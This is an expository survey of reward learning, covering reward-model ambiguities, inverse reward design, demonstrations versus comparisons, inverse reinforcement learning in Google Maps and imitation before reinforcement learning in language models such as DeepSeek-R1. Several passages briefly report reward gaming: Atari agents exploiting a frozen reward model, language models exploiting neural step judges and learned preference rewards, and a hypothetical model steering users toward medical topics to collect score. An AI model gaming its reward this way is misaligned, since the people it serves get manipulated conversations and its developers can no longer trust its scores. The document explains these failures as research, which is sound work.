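### The free constant for each prompt

Developers of language models often ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt, then train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict the choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that only differences in score between answers to the same prompt affect the fit. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits equally well for any function c.

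In the table, both rewards predict that people will choose the good answer 88% of the time.

| Prompt | Answer | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking question | Good | 2 | 2 |
| Cooking question | Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Medical question | Good | 2 | 7 |
| Medical question | Poor | 0 | 5 |

The extra 5 does no harm if the model only has to answer the prompt it is given, because it raises the reward for every possible answer equally. This remains true when training penalises divergence from a default policy, because the 5 cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

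The constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts. A filter that keeps answers scoring above 4 would keep the poor medical answer and discard the good cooking one. The average score would rise if users asked more medical questions, even if the answers did not improve. The constant also matters when an answer influences the next prompt. A model trained to maximise its total score over a conversation could gain 5 points by steering the user towards medicine. Comparing whole conversations that begin with the same prompt would expose this error, because the constants of later prompts would affect which conversation scored higher.

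People can also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that this significantly improved reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. Such comparisons also link the constants of different prompts, provided people can sensibly judge answers to unrelated prompts against each other, such as a recipe against a diagnosis.

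A developer can also collect absolute judgements. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average score and a spread, because people disagree. It proves that comparisons determine neither the absolute level of the scores nor their scale. A developer can determine both from how often an answer's score exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. For example, if it exceeds 0 in 84% of cases and 1 in 50%, the average and standard deviation are both 1.

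*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons also can't identify correlations between people's tastes for different options, while asking for the best of three can. Suppose people choose evenly between a car and a red bus, between a car and a blue bus, and between the two buses. If tastes for the three are independent, each would get a third of the choices when all are on offer. If people see the buses as the same thing, the car would get half.

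### A written reward as evidence about the intended one

Designers usually test a written reward in the situations they have in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should trust the reward only as far as those situations justify. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour, by the designer's real standards, in the training environment:

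P(written reward | intended weights w) ∝ exp(β w · φ).

Here φ lists how much of each feature, such as time spent on grass, the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in training. The weights w measure how much the designer values each feature, and a larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward, given the written one.

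In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map contains grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive through it.

Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 10 and each step gives −1. The direct path takes four steps, one of them across lava, and the detour takes eight. Alice might intend a lava weight of −10, 0 or 10, all equally plausible beforehand. Her map had no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero whatever reward she wrote. The lava weight therefore drops out of the formula, and the three candidates stay equally plausible. A candidate that rewards grass becomes less plausible, because under her reward the robot avoided grass that it could have crossed.

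| Path | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava 10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Uncertainty about the reward isn't enough to make the robot take the detour, because the direct path still has the higher average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it plan for the worst plausible reward, which makes it take the detour. It would also avoid unfamiliar terrain that turned out to be gold. Adding a constant to a reward function is usually harmless, but when planning for the worst case, it can change which candidate reward function is worst. In their tests, scoring each candidate relative to the behaviour expected in training worked best.

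They tested the method on simulated maps with 5% lava, after training on maps with none. Robots using it entered lava less often than robots that maximised the written reward as given, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 numerical measurements of each square. The task was much harder when the written reward relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The designer was simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

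In one approximation from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the robot works out what it would have done in training under the written reward, then runs IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour. A written reward can therefore stand in for demonstrations in the environment its designer had in mind, but it leaves much the same gaps as those demonstrations would. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and infers one intended reward from all of them, much as an observer could by watching an expert in each.

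### When a second source narrows the candidates

Combining two sources leaves only the rewards that fit both. Skalse and colleagues prove that this narrows the possible rewards more than either source alone whenever each rules out some ambiguity that the other leaves. For example, exact Q-values rule out shaping but not S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action. The exact total reward of each whole recording rules out redistribution but allows some shaping. Together, the Q-values and totals determine the reward for every transition the agent can reach.

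Most practical sources don't complement each other this well in a single environment. Shaping doesn't change how optimal or soft-optimal experts behave, or how whole recordings compare if the potential is the same in every starting state. Nobody can demonstrate or film an impossible transition, so none of these sources can reveal its reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity.

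Their results also imply that unlimited noisy comparisons of whole recordings would make a soft-optimal expert's demonstrations redundant, because an observer with the right model of both the judge and the expert could calculate what the expert does from the comparisons alone. Even unlimited demonstrations wouldn't make the comparisons redundant. In practice, the main reasons to use both are limited data and imperfect models.

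### Experiments with demonstrations and comparisons

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a program made these comparisons using the hidden score.

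With about 1,000 comparisons, the method that combined them with demonstrations beat imitation in seven of the nine games, and it outplayed the human expert in Pong and Enduro. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where random play rarely reaches anything worth comparing. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus 1,100 comparisons worked better than 6,800 comparisons alone. Demonstrations lowered performance in Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly.

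When people instead of the program made the comparisons, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in three. Some judges had tried to encourage promising moves, and the agents got stuck repeating them. Agents also learned to exploit errors in the reward model when it was frozen and new comparisons no longer corrected it.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) used demonstrations to narrow the range of plausible rewards, then chose comparisons to narrow it further. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. Three demonstrations worked less well than one for the arm, probably because good demonstrations were hard to produce and poor ones led the algorithm to assign high probability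 to the wrong reward.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the arm better at the task when it was trained with comparisons (p = 0.02). With demonstrations alone, it often didn't try to reach the goal because it had learned to avoid a nearby obstacle too strongly. People didn't find the combined method easier to use, though, and each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate. A later thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), includes a theorem that starting with demonstrations and then moving to comparisons is the most efficient order.

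These methods need a model of the judge's noise. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by turning each comparison into a linear inequality, which requires the preferred recording's total reward to be at least the other's, minus an allowance for mistakes. The method then looks for a reward that satisfies both these inequalities and the ones that make the expert nearly optimal. Requiring a positive gap between the total rewards of some recordings also excludes the zero reward.

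Suppose a judge comparing three options always prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first two, a Bradley–Terry fit with limited reward sizes can rank the second option highest, because widening the gap between the first two explains more of the data. Treating the comparisons as inequalities between rewards gives the right order. In random problems with 10 states and two actions, repeated 200 times for each amount of data, adding comparisons to demonstrations reduced the error. The expert chose the better action only 52% of the time, so the demonstrations were weak evidence and left a lot of room for improvement.

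*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) compared mixtures of feedback while holding the total amount fixed, so using both demonstrations and comparisons meant half as much of each. Its algorithm, LEOPARD, ranks each demonstration above the agent's current behaviour. In four simulated tasks with 16 runs each, LEOPARD outperformed two other ways of combining the sources, including the common one of training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. But demonstrations alone did best on two of the tasks. The demonstrations came from a program trained on the true reward, so they were probably better than most people's would be. The experiment is good evidence for LEOPARD, but much weaker evidence that it is always best to divide a fixed amount of feedback between the two sources.

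### What each source adds

A demonstration is implicitly preferred to a huge number of things the expert could have done instead, whereas a comparison covers only two recordings, so a single demonstration can replace 20 comparisons. It can also show good behaviour that nobody had thought to include in a comparison. But it provides little information about places the expert avoids. In a grid world, *MAVRL* (2026) found that demonstrations gave confident reward estimates along the expert's path but left large areas uncertain. Comparisons covered more ground, but sometimes led to high reward estimates for squares that were merely on the way to the goal.

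Comparisons can also show which mistakes are worse. In the earlier two-button example, even unlimited demonstrations from an optimal expert couldn't show whether always switching was better than never moving. If a judge compares recordings of both behaviours that start in A, the judge will prefer switching almost always under one candidate reward but only about a third of the time under the other. A few such comparisons would probably be enough to answer the question.

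In a comparison, the observer also knows exactly which options the judge was choosing between. Freedman and colleagues point out that with a demonstration or a written reward, the observer has to guess which alternatives the person considered.

People don't always want a machine to act as they do. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves. A car trained to imitate their driving would have driven too aggressively for them, however many recordings they supplied.

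## When does a designer need demonstrations in addition to a reward function?

Many designers already have a reward function, or at least a short list of plausible ones. Expert demonstrations take time to collect, and whether they would add anything depends on what the designer still can't work out.

If one policy is best under every reward function on the list and the designer can find it, demonstrations might shorten the list but wouldn't change the choice of policy. They can improve that choice only if no policy is best under every reward on the list, or if the designer can't use the reward to find the right policy. The search may be too hard, or other policies may score just as well as the one the designer wants.

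### Matching an expert without watching

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, study a learner that answers questions and is given a finite list of possible rewards, but not told which one is true. They prove that if the demonstrator's answers are the best possible under every reward on the list, the learner can do as well without demonstrations. For each question, it picks the answer with the highest total reward across the list.

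This works because the demonstrator's answer reaches the maximum of every reward, so the highest possible total is the sum of those maxima. An answer that fell short on one reward couldn't make up for it on another, so any answer with the highest total is best under every reward.

The same argument applies to sequences of actions, because a policy's value under the sum of two rewards is the sum of its values under each. In an earlier two-button example, one candidate reward had a penalty of 3 for staying in A and 1 for leaving B, and the other had penalties of 1 and 4. Their sum has penalties of 4 and 5, and the best policy under it is to go to B and stay there. The expert did this, but the designer could have worked out the policy from the summed reward without watching the expert.

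Adding a third candidate that gives 10 for staying in A and nothing otherwise makes the sum favour staying in A, which is a mistake if either of the first two candidates is true. Seeing an optimal expert press button 2 in A once would rule out the third candidate.

When the candidates disagree, the number of demonstrations needed depends on how good the demonstrator is. Suppose there are N candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and the learner must perform within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ. If the demonstrator is optimal under the true reward, the learner needs on the order of log(N/δ)/ε demonstrations in the worst case, so doubling N adds little. If the demonstrator can be arbitrarily bad, the learner needs on the order of log(N/δ)/ε², which is about 100 times as many when ε = 0.01.

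Chakraborty and Ma illustrate the difference with a question that has two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. The learner has to find out which answer is more common, and distinguishing 52% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 2,500 demonstrations. A learner that is scored on the better of two answers can submit both. Chakraborty and Ma prove that when two or more answers are allowed, the number of demonstrations needed always grows as 1/ε again.

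A designer doesn't need demonstrations for chess, because the rules define the reward and self-play finds strong policies. An agent playing a copy of itself faces an opponent of equal strength, so it keeps seeing both good and bad results as it improves. Programs trained this way also surpassed the best human Go players. But self-play can't teach a driving agent which side of the road other people use, even though its reward is equally clear.

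### Trade-offs that nobody can write down

Driving is also a standard example of a task whose reward is hard to specify. Abbeel and Ng pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that a designer may know what a good driver cares about without knowing how to trade one thing off against another, such as how many seconds of delay are worth one uncomfortable lane change. Candidate reward functions that make this trade-off differently have different best policies, so demonstrations can help.

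Their algorithm assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They show that although the algorithm may never find the weights, its policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own reward.

Google Maps has used the approach on a much larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that infers what travellers want from the routes they take. Each road segment is a state with a reward, usually negative, and each turn is an action. The best route has the highest total reward. The largest version has 360 million reward parameters and learned from 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published real-world application of IRL.

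The researchers compared it with two simpler methods. One picks the fastest route, and the other adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table shows how often each method's route exactly matched the route the traveller took. The last two columns cover nine test areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham.

| Routing method | Cars, worldwide | Cars, test areas | Two-wheelers, test areas |
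|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Inferred reward, simple version | – | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Inferred reward, largest version | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The largest version achieved a relative improvement over the hand-tuned penalties of 15.9% for cars worldwide and 24.1% for two-wheelers. For two-wheelers, the hand-tuned penalties did slightly worse than no penalties, so they were probably tuned for car drivers.

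The simple version weights a modest set of road features and has about 3,900 parameters. For cars, it produced just over a third of the total gain in the test areas. Most of the rest came from giving each road segment its own adjustment, and some of these adjustments have little to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system learned a large positive reward for that segment, which corrected the route by compensating for the map error.

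An exact match shows that the system predicted the traveller's choice, but it is weaker evidence that the route was good. The travellers were using navigation at the time, so many of them were presumably following a suggested route. The researchers acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want. They also found that rewards learned in one region predicted routes less well in others.

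Inferring a reward was more practical than copying drivers directly, because which turn to take at a junction depends on the destination. A policy would need separate choices for every destination. A reward needs only one number per permitted turn, which the system can calculate in advance and give to an ordinary route-finding program.

A designer could also settle a trade-off by asking travellers to compare pairs of routes, which might be cheaper than using recordings when only a few weights are unknown. Such comparisons would be much less practical for finding one misplaced gate among hundreds of millions of road segments.

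### Tasks that no reward on states and actions expresses

Sometimes a designer knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable but cannot specify it with a reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state can make those four better than all the others.

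For example, suppose the designer of the two-button world wants the agent to press the same button in both states, but doesn't mind which. Pressing button 1 everywhere means never moving, and pressing button 2 everywhere means always switching. If never moving is optimal, button 1 is a best action in both A and B. If always switching is also optimal, button 2 is a best action in both states too. The buttons are then equally good in each state, so going to B and staying there is also optimal, even though it uses a different button in each state.

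It doesn't help to ask only that both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in A or B, and the discount factor is 0.5. Adding up how often each policy presses each button, after discounting, gives

½ (V(go to B) + V(go to A)) = ¾ V(never move) + ¼ V(always switch)

for every reward on states and actions. The right-hand side can't be lower than the worse of the two acceptable policies. At least one unacceptable policy therefore does as well as that one or better.

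IRL can't solve this problem if it infers the same kind of reward. If the observer watches one expert who always presses button 1, the inferred reward may favour button 1 but not consistency. If the observer also watches an expert who always presses button 2, and assumes that both experts have the same reward, the only rewards that fit make every policy equally good.

Direct imitation works if the imitator copies just one of the experts. An imitator that learns from both and predicts the next press from the current state alone will choose each button half the time, so it would press the same button ten times in a row only about once in 512 attempts. An imitator that can also see its own earlier presses can learn to repeat them.

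The designer can use the same idea without demonstrations by adding the last button pressed to the state. A reward of 1 for repeating the last press then makes all the consistent behaviours, and no others, optimal. This only triples the number of states here, because the last press can be button 1, button 2 or none. For tasks that depend on a long history, the number of states can grow too fast for the agent to learn. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying rewards without memory.

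They also found an efficient way to check whether a set of acceptable policies has a suitable reward in a known environment. Their algorithm calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same value and makes that value exceed the other policies' values by the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists. In tests on random tasks in small environments, some tasks failed the check under nearly all conditions, and failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

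This result matters less in practice than it might seem. As an earlier section showed, for any policy that always takes the same action in a given state, some reward makes it the only optimal policy. A designer who doesn't care which button the agent uses can just reward button 1. The difficulty arises when the choice has to stay open, for example because the agent must follow whichever convention it encounters. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may face the problem more often.

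### Rewards that are right but too rare to find

Suppose an agent must press the correct one of two buttons 20 times in a row to cross a narrow ledge. A wrong press ends the attempt, and the agent gets a reward only if it reaches the far end. The reward fully determines the best policy. But an agent that presses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million, and learns nothing from the reward until its first success.

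Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, show how one recording can remove most of this searching. The agent starts from a state in the recording that is one press from the end. It soon finds the correct press, and training moves the starting point back by one. At each stage, the agent has to find only one new press, which takes two attempts on average if it guesses at random. An agent that remembers every success would need about 40 attempts and 230 presses for the whole ledge. In their experiments, the time needed grew with the square of the ledge's length instead of exponentially.

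They then applied the method to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded a single game that scored 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The trained agent scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than they had, and it used a key that reappears after a while, which they hadn't known about. The agent could beat the recording because it was trained to maximise the game's score and used the recording only to choose where each training game started.

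The method needs a simulator that can restart from any recorded state. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers couldn't check how consistent the results were across runs. The agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated some of its actions. The method also worked much less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

An expert can also help by doing the first part of a task. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that for agents with simple exploration methods, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With a guide policy that reaches the important states, the number need only grow polynomially. The guide policy could be trained to imitate demonstrations.

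But a rare reward doesn't always require an expert. If the agent on the ledge recognises where it is and remembers which presses ended in a fall, it learns the correct button for one more position from each failure. It will therefore succeed by its 21st attempt. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem, called a combination lock, that agents can solve with a polynomial number of samples by deliberately trying untested actions. Versions in which the agent can't easily recognise its state remain hard.

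The designer can also add intermediate rewards. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a case in which learning from the original reward alone takes exponentially many samples. A bonus for exploring new states reduces the number of samples to roughly quadratic, and combining the bonus with a learned shaping reward makes it linear.

It also matters whether the reward is rare or late. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solve a simple mathematical model of an agent learning to chase a moving target. In their model, having few rewarding actions can slow learning exponentially, whereas delaying the reward adds only a fairly short extra phase. If the environment varies a lot, the slowdown becomes polynomial because the variation acts as a curriculum.

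### Example answers before reinforcement learning

The same search problem arises when language models learn to solve hard maths questions. A model writes a long solution, and a program checks only the final answer. Developers often first train the model to reproduce example solutions, a form of imitation learning called supervised fine-tuning.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, describe a solution as a path through a tree with B options at each of H steps. They prove that any method that learns only from the final reward must, on some problem, try at least Bᴴ/4 complete solutions to be right half the time. With two options and 20 steps, this is about 260,000. The clever agent on the ledge didn't need so many attempts because it fell as soon as it made a mistake, whereas here the method gets no sign of a wrong step until the solution is complete.

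The method reveals part of a correct solution and lets the model finish it, then gradually shortens the hint to nothing. It needs at most on the order of BH⁵ log B attempts. Ignoring constants, this bound is over 4 million for 20 steps, which is too large to show that hints help. For 50 steps, it is about 430 million, compared with a minimum of 280 trillion attempts without hints.

In experiments on arithmetic puzzles, maths problems and logic puzzles, the method generally did better than either imitation or reinforcement learning alone. The models had at most 3 billion parameters. But for the smallest Llama model, reinforcement learning with hints did worse than plain imitation until Liu and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce the hints. This suggests that the examples gave small models knowledge they lacked, as well as helping them search.

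*POPE* (2026) reports a similar benefit from showing a model the beginning of a human solution. The model solved 10% more of a set of hard problems, where a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, and what it learned carried over to problems without hints. The partial solutions were poor examples to imitate, so they helped by bringing the model close enough to a correct answer to find one.

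Other models have learned to reason without any example solutions at this stage. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding only correct final answers and a required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's.

The starting figure of 15.6% helps to explain this success. Training sampled 16 answers to each question. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, at least one of 16 independent answers will be correct about 93% of the time. The model therefore received rewards often, at least on questions of that difficulty. Earlier imitation also helped a great deal. The model had first learned to predict a huge amount of human text, including a lot of maths and code, and DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that some of the web pages it was trained on contained answers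 written by OpenAI's models.

More recent experiments mostly fit this explanation. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a task where a model must build a database and look things up in it. Reinforcement learning alone failed, even with careful instructions and a reward for the right format, because the untrained model rarely produced anything usable. A brief period of imitation was enough for reinforcement learning to start working, and longer periods led to about the same final performance.

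*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of using examples to train Llama-3.1-8B. Methods that mixed imitation and reinforcement learning from the start earned almost no reward at first and improved slowly. Imitation alone scored 33.9, 12.4 points higher than the best mixed method, and the model trained this way earned frequent rewards as soon as reinforcement learning began.

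Demonstrations can also do harm. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) uses three benchmarks to compare four ways of training a model to answer questions about videos.

| Training | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| Imitating worked examples | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

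Imitation made the model worse on all three, and reinforcement learning didn't reverse the decline. The original model could already answer many of the questions, so it needed little help with the search. The developers also say such worked examples are often noisy.

A good score after imitation doesn't guarantee a good final model, according to work cited in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026). A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that imitation before reinforcement learning helps only under some conditions. It also describes a dispute about what models learn from the examples. In one study, as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, which suggests that the model mainly learned a format. In another, models combined simple skills from examples to solve new problems,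 which is harder to explain as learning a format.

Developers could instead reward each correct step. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of reasoning, this reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the number of steps. But something has to judge the steps, and DeepSeek-AI chose not to use a neural network for this because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

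### When the reward leaves something out

DeepSeek-R1-Zero often gave correct answers that people found hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning. The reward was no higher for keeping to one language, so nothing in training discouraged mixing. DeepSeek-AI suspects that the mixing came from the original training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

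For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company used both demonstrations and a change to the reward. It started with several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. A separate test showed that this extra reward slightly reduced performance, so the choice of language must have had some effect on the original reward. A designer who adds such a term has to decide how much accuracy to give up for readability.

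The table shows scores after each stage of training. AIME tests maths, IF-Eval tests how well a model follows instructions, and ArenaHard compares the model's general answers with those of another model.

| Model and training | AIME | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1, stage 1: imitating readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
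| Stage 2: reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Stage 3: imitating more examples, including general writing | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Stage 4: reinforcement learning with added rewards for helpfulness and safety | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Training on the first examples produced a model that followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at maths. DeepSeek-AI attributes the weaker maths to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost maths performance. The largest later improvement in general answers came in stage 4, which used rewards and no new demonstrations. The helpfulness reward came from a model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged. The company used its learned preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, to keep the model from exploiting errors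 in those rewards.

Once a designer notices words in the wrong language, they are easy to count. When the missing quality can be measured like this, adding a reward for it often takes less work than collecting demonstrations, and the reward continues to apply throughout training. Demonstrations are more useful for qualities that people can show but can't easily measure, such as a clear explanation, and they may include good habits that the designer never thought to ask for. If the reward still ignores those habits, later reinforcement learning can gradually erase them. Developers can limit this by penalising the model for departing from the policy it learned by imitation, a method used to keep the Diplomacy agent close to human play.

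## When is copying the expert enough, and when must its reward be inferred?

A designer can use demonstrations to copy the expert's actions or to infer the reward behind those actions. If the agent only has to do as well as the expert in the same environment, the designer needs neither an exact copy of the expert's behaviour nor the exact reward.

### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent can perform nearly as well as an expert without finding the expert's reward. In their proof, the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. For a driver, the features might record the car's lane and whether it has just hit another car. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

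Let μ(π) be the list of discounted feature totals that an agent can expect to collect under policy π. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of the policy is the same weighted sum of these totals, w · μ(π). If the distance between the agent's totals and the expert's is at most ε, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

for every permitted w, including the true one, so the agent doesn't need to know the weights.

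The agent doesn't have to take the same actions as the expert. If the features record only steps and arrivals, a courier who goes north first matches one who goes east first. If the expert also cares about something the features leave out, such as a dangerous crossing on the northern route, the agent may do worse than the expert. Abbeel and Ng show that this extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error that the omission causes in any state's reward.

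Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, then trains a policy that is optimal for those weights. It stops when the margin is at most ε. At that point, some mixture of the policies has totals within ε of the expert's. The mixture picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. The algorithm chooses weights only to separate the expert from the policies found so far, so the final weights may not resemble the true ones.

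The number of demonstrations that is sure to be enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

(2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ).

With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10 and 95% confidence, about 12,000 demonstrations are sufficient, however many states there are. In practice, far fewer can be enough. On a simulated grid of 16,384 squares, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while a method that repeated the expert's action in squares the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere needed many more.

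Abbeel and Ng also tested the algorithm in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm produced a policy for each. The "nice" driver and the policy learned from that style both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The driver never crashed, and the policy almost never did. The "nasty" driver, who tried to hit other cars, was in a collision 12% of the time, and the learned policy was in one 13% of the time.

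The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the two lanes' learned weights were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The policy still used the middle lane more, as the driver had. The experiment is more a demonstration than a strict test, because it had no true reward to score the policies against and a person chose which of the 30 or so to keep.

### Copying actions and compounding errors

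Feature matching needs a model or simulator of the environment because it trains a new policy in every round. Behaviour cloning, a simple form of imitation that predicts the expert's action from the state, needs only recordings of the expert.

The main worry is that errors compound. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every second on the road, and its cloned driver steers it into a ditch about once in 1,000 seconds. The expert never drove into a ditch, so the clone hasn't learned to get out of one and loses all the remaining points. It loses 4.9 points on average over a 100-second drive and 18.8 over a 200-second drive, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace this quadratic dependence on the length of the task to a 2010 analysis by Ross and Bagnell.

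One remedy is to let the learner act while the expert indicates the right action in every state the learner reaches. The DAgger algorithm trains on these corrections. If a single mistake adds at most a fixed amount of loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the total loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But the expert has to be available throughout training.

Foster and colleagues show that cloning often does better than the classic analysis suggests. The driving example keeps the error rate per second fixed, but longer recordings also give the learner more chances to rule out bad policies. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner chooses from a finite list of such policies that includes the expert's. A policy that departs from the expert at some point in a share p of all drives will match all n recordings with probability (1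 − p)ⁿ. With a million policies on the list and 1,000 recordings, the learner can be 95% confident that every policy that matches all the recordings departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of drives, however long they are. A departure loses at most the reward for the whole drive, so the loss grows no faster than the drive's length.

Their theorems give similar results for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. If the expert acts randomly, quadratic growth is still unavoidable in the worst case, but growth is linear under a condition similar to the one for DAgger. Growth can also be quadratic if the learner needs a separate policy for every time step, because data from one step then don't help with the others.

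Foster and colleagues found that lengthening a simulated walking task and an Atari game didn't increase the clone's loss as a share of the possible reward. Their main results assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A driving clone that can't see the mirrors the expert checks doesn't meet this assumption, however many recordings it has.

### What copying cannot do

Even a perfect copy of the expert does only what the expert would do. An inferred reward can offer more, but what the data must determine about that reward depends on how it will be used.

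| Aim | What an inferred reward adds | What the data must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Act well in a changed environment | The agent can plan again | A policy that is good in the new environment |
| Do better than the expert | The agent can avoid the expert's mistakes | A policy that is better than the expert's in the same environment |
| Explain the expert's choices | An account of what the expert values | The reward itself, up to a constant |

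One expert's behaviour usually isn't enough when the environment changes, as in the example of the rewired buttons. Behaviour from experts in several environments is enough if watching an expert in the new environment wouldn't rule out any more candidate rewards. A copy can also work when the changes resemble those in its recordings. Rawat and Rust note that economists can sometimes predict a policy's effects without inferring preferences, if the policy has varied enough in the past.

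An agent can do better than an expert that makes mistakes, but not better than an optimal one. For example, if the two-button expert that presses the better button three quarters of the time has the reward that gives about 2 more per press in B, a copy that reproduces its mistakes earns −0.12 on average. An agent that plans with the inferred reward earns 0.42. The candidate rewards differ only by potential shaping, so the gain is 0.55 under all of them and the designer doesn't need to know which one is true.

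But the designer needs the right behavioural model. If the expert had a hidden reason for each of its rarer presses, its average total, including the hidden rewards, would be 1. An agent that treated those presses as mistakes and corrected them would earn only 0.42.

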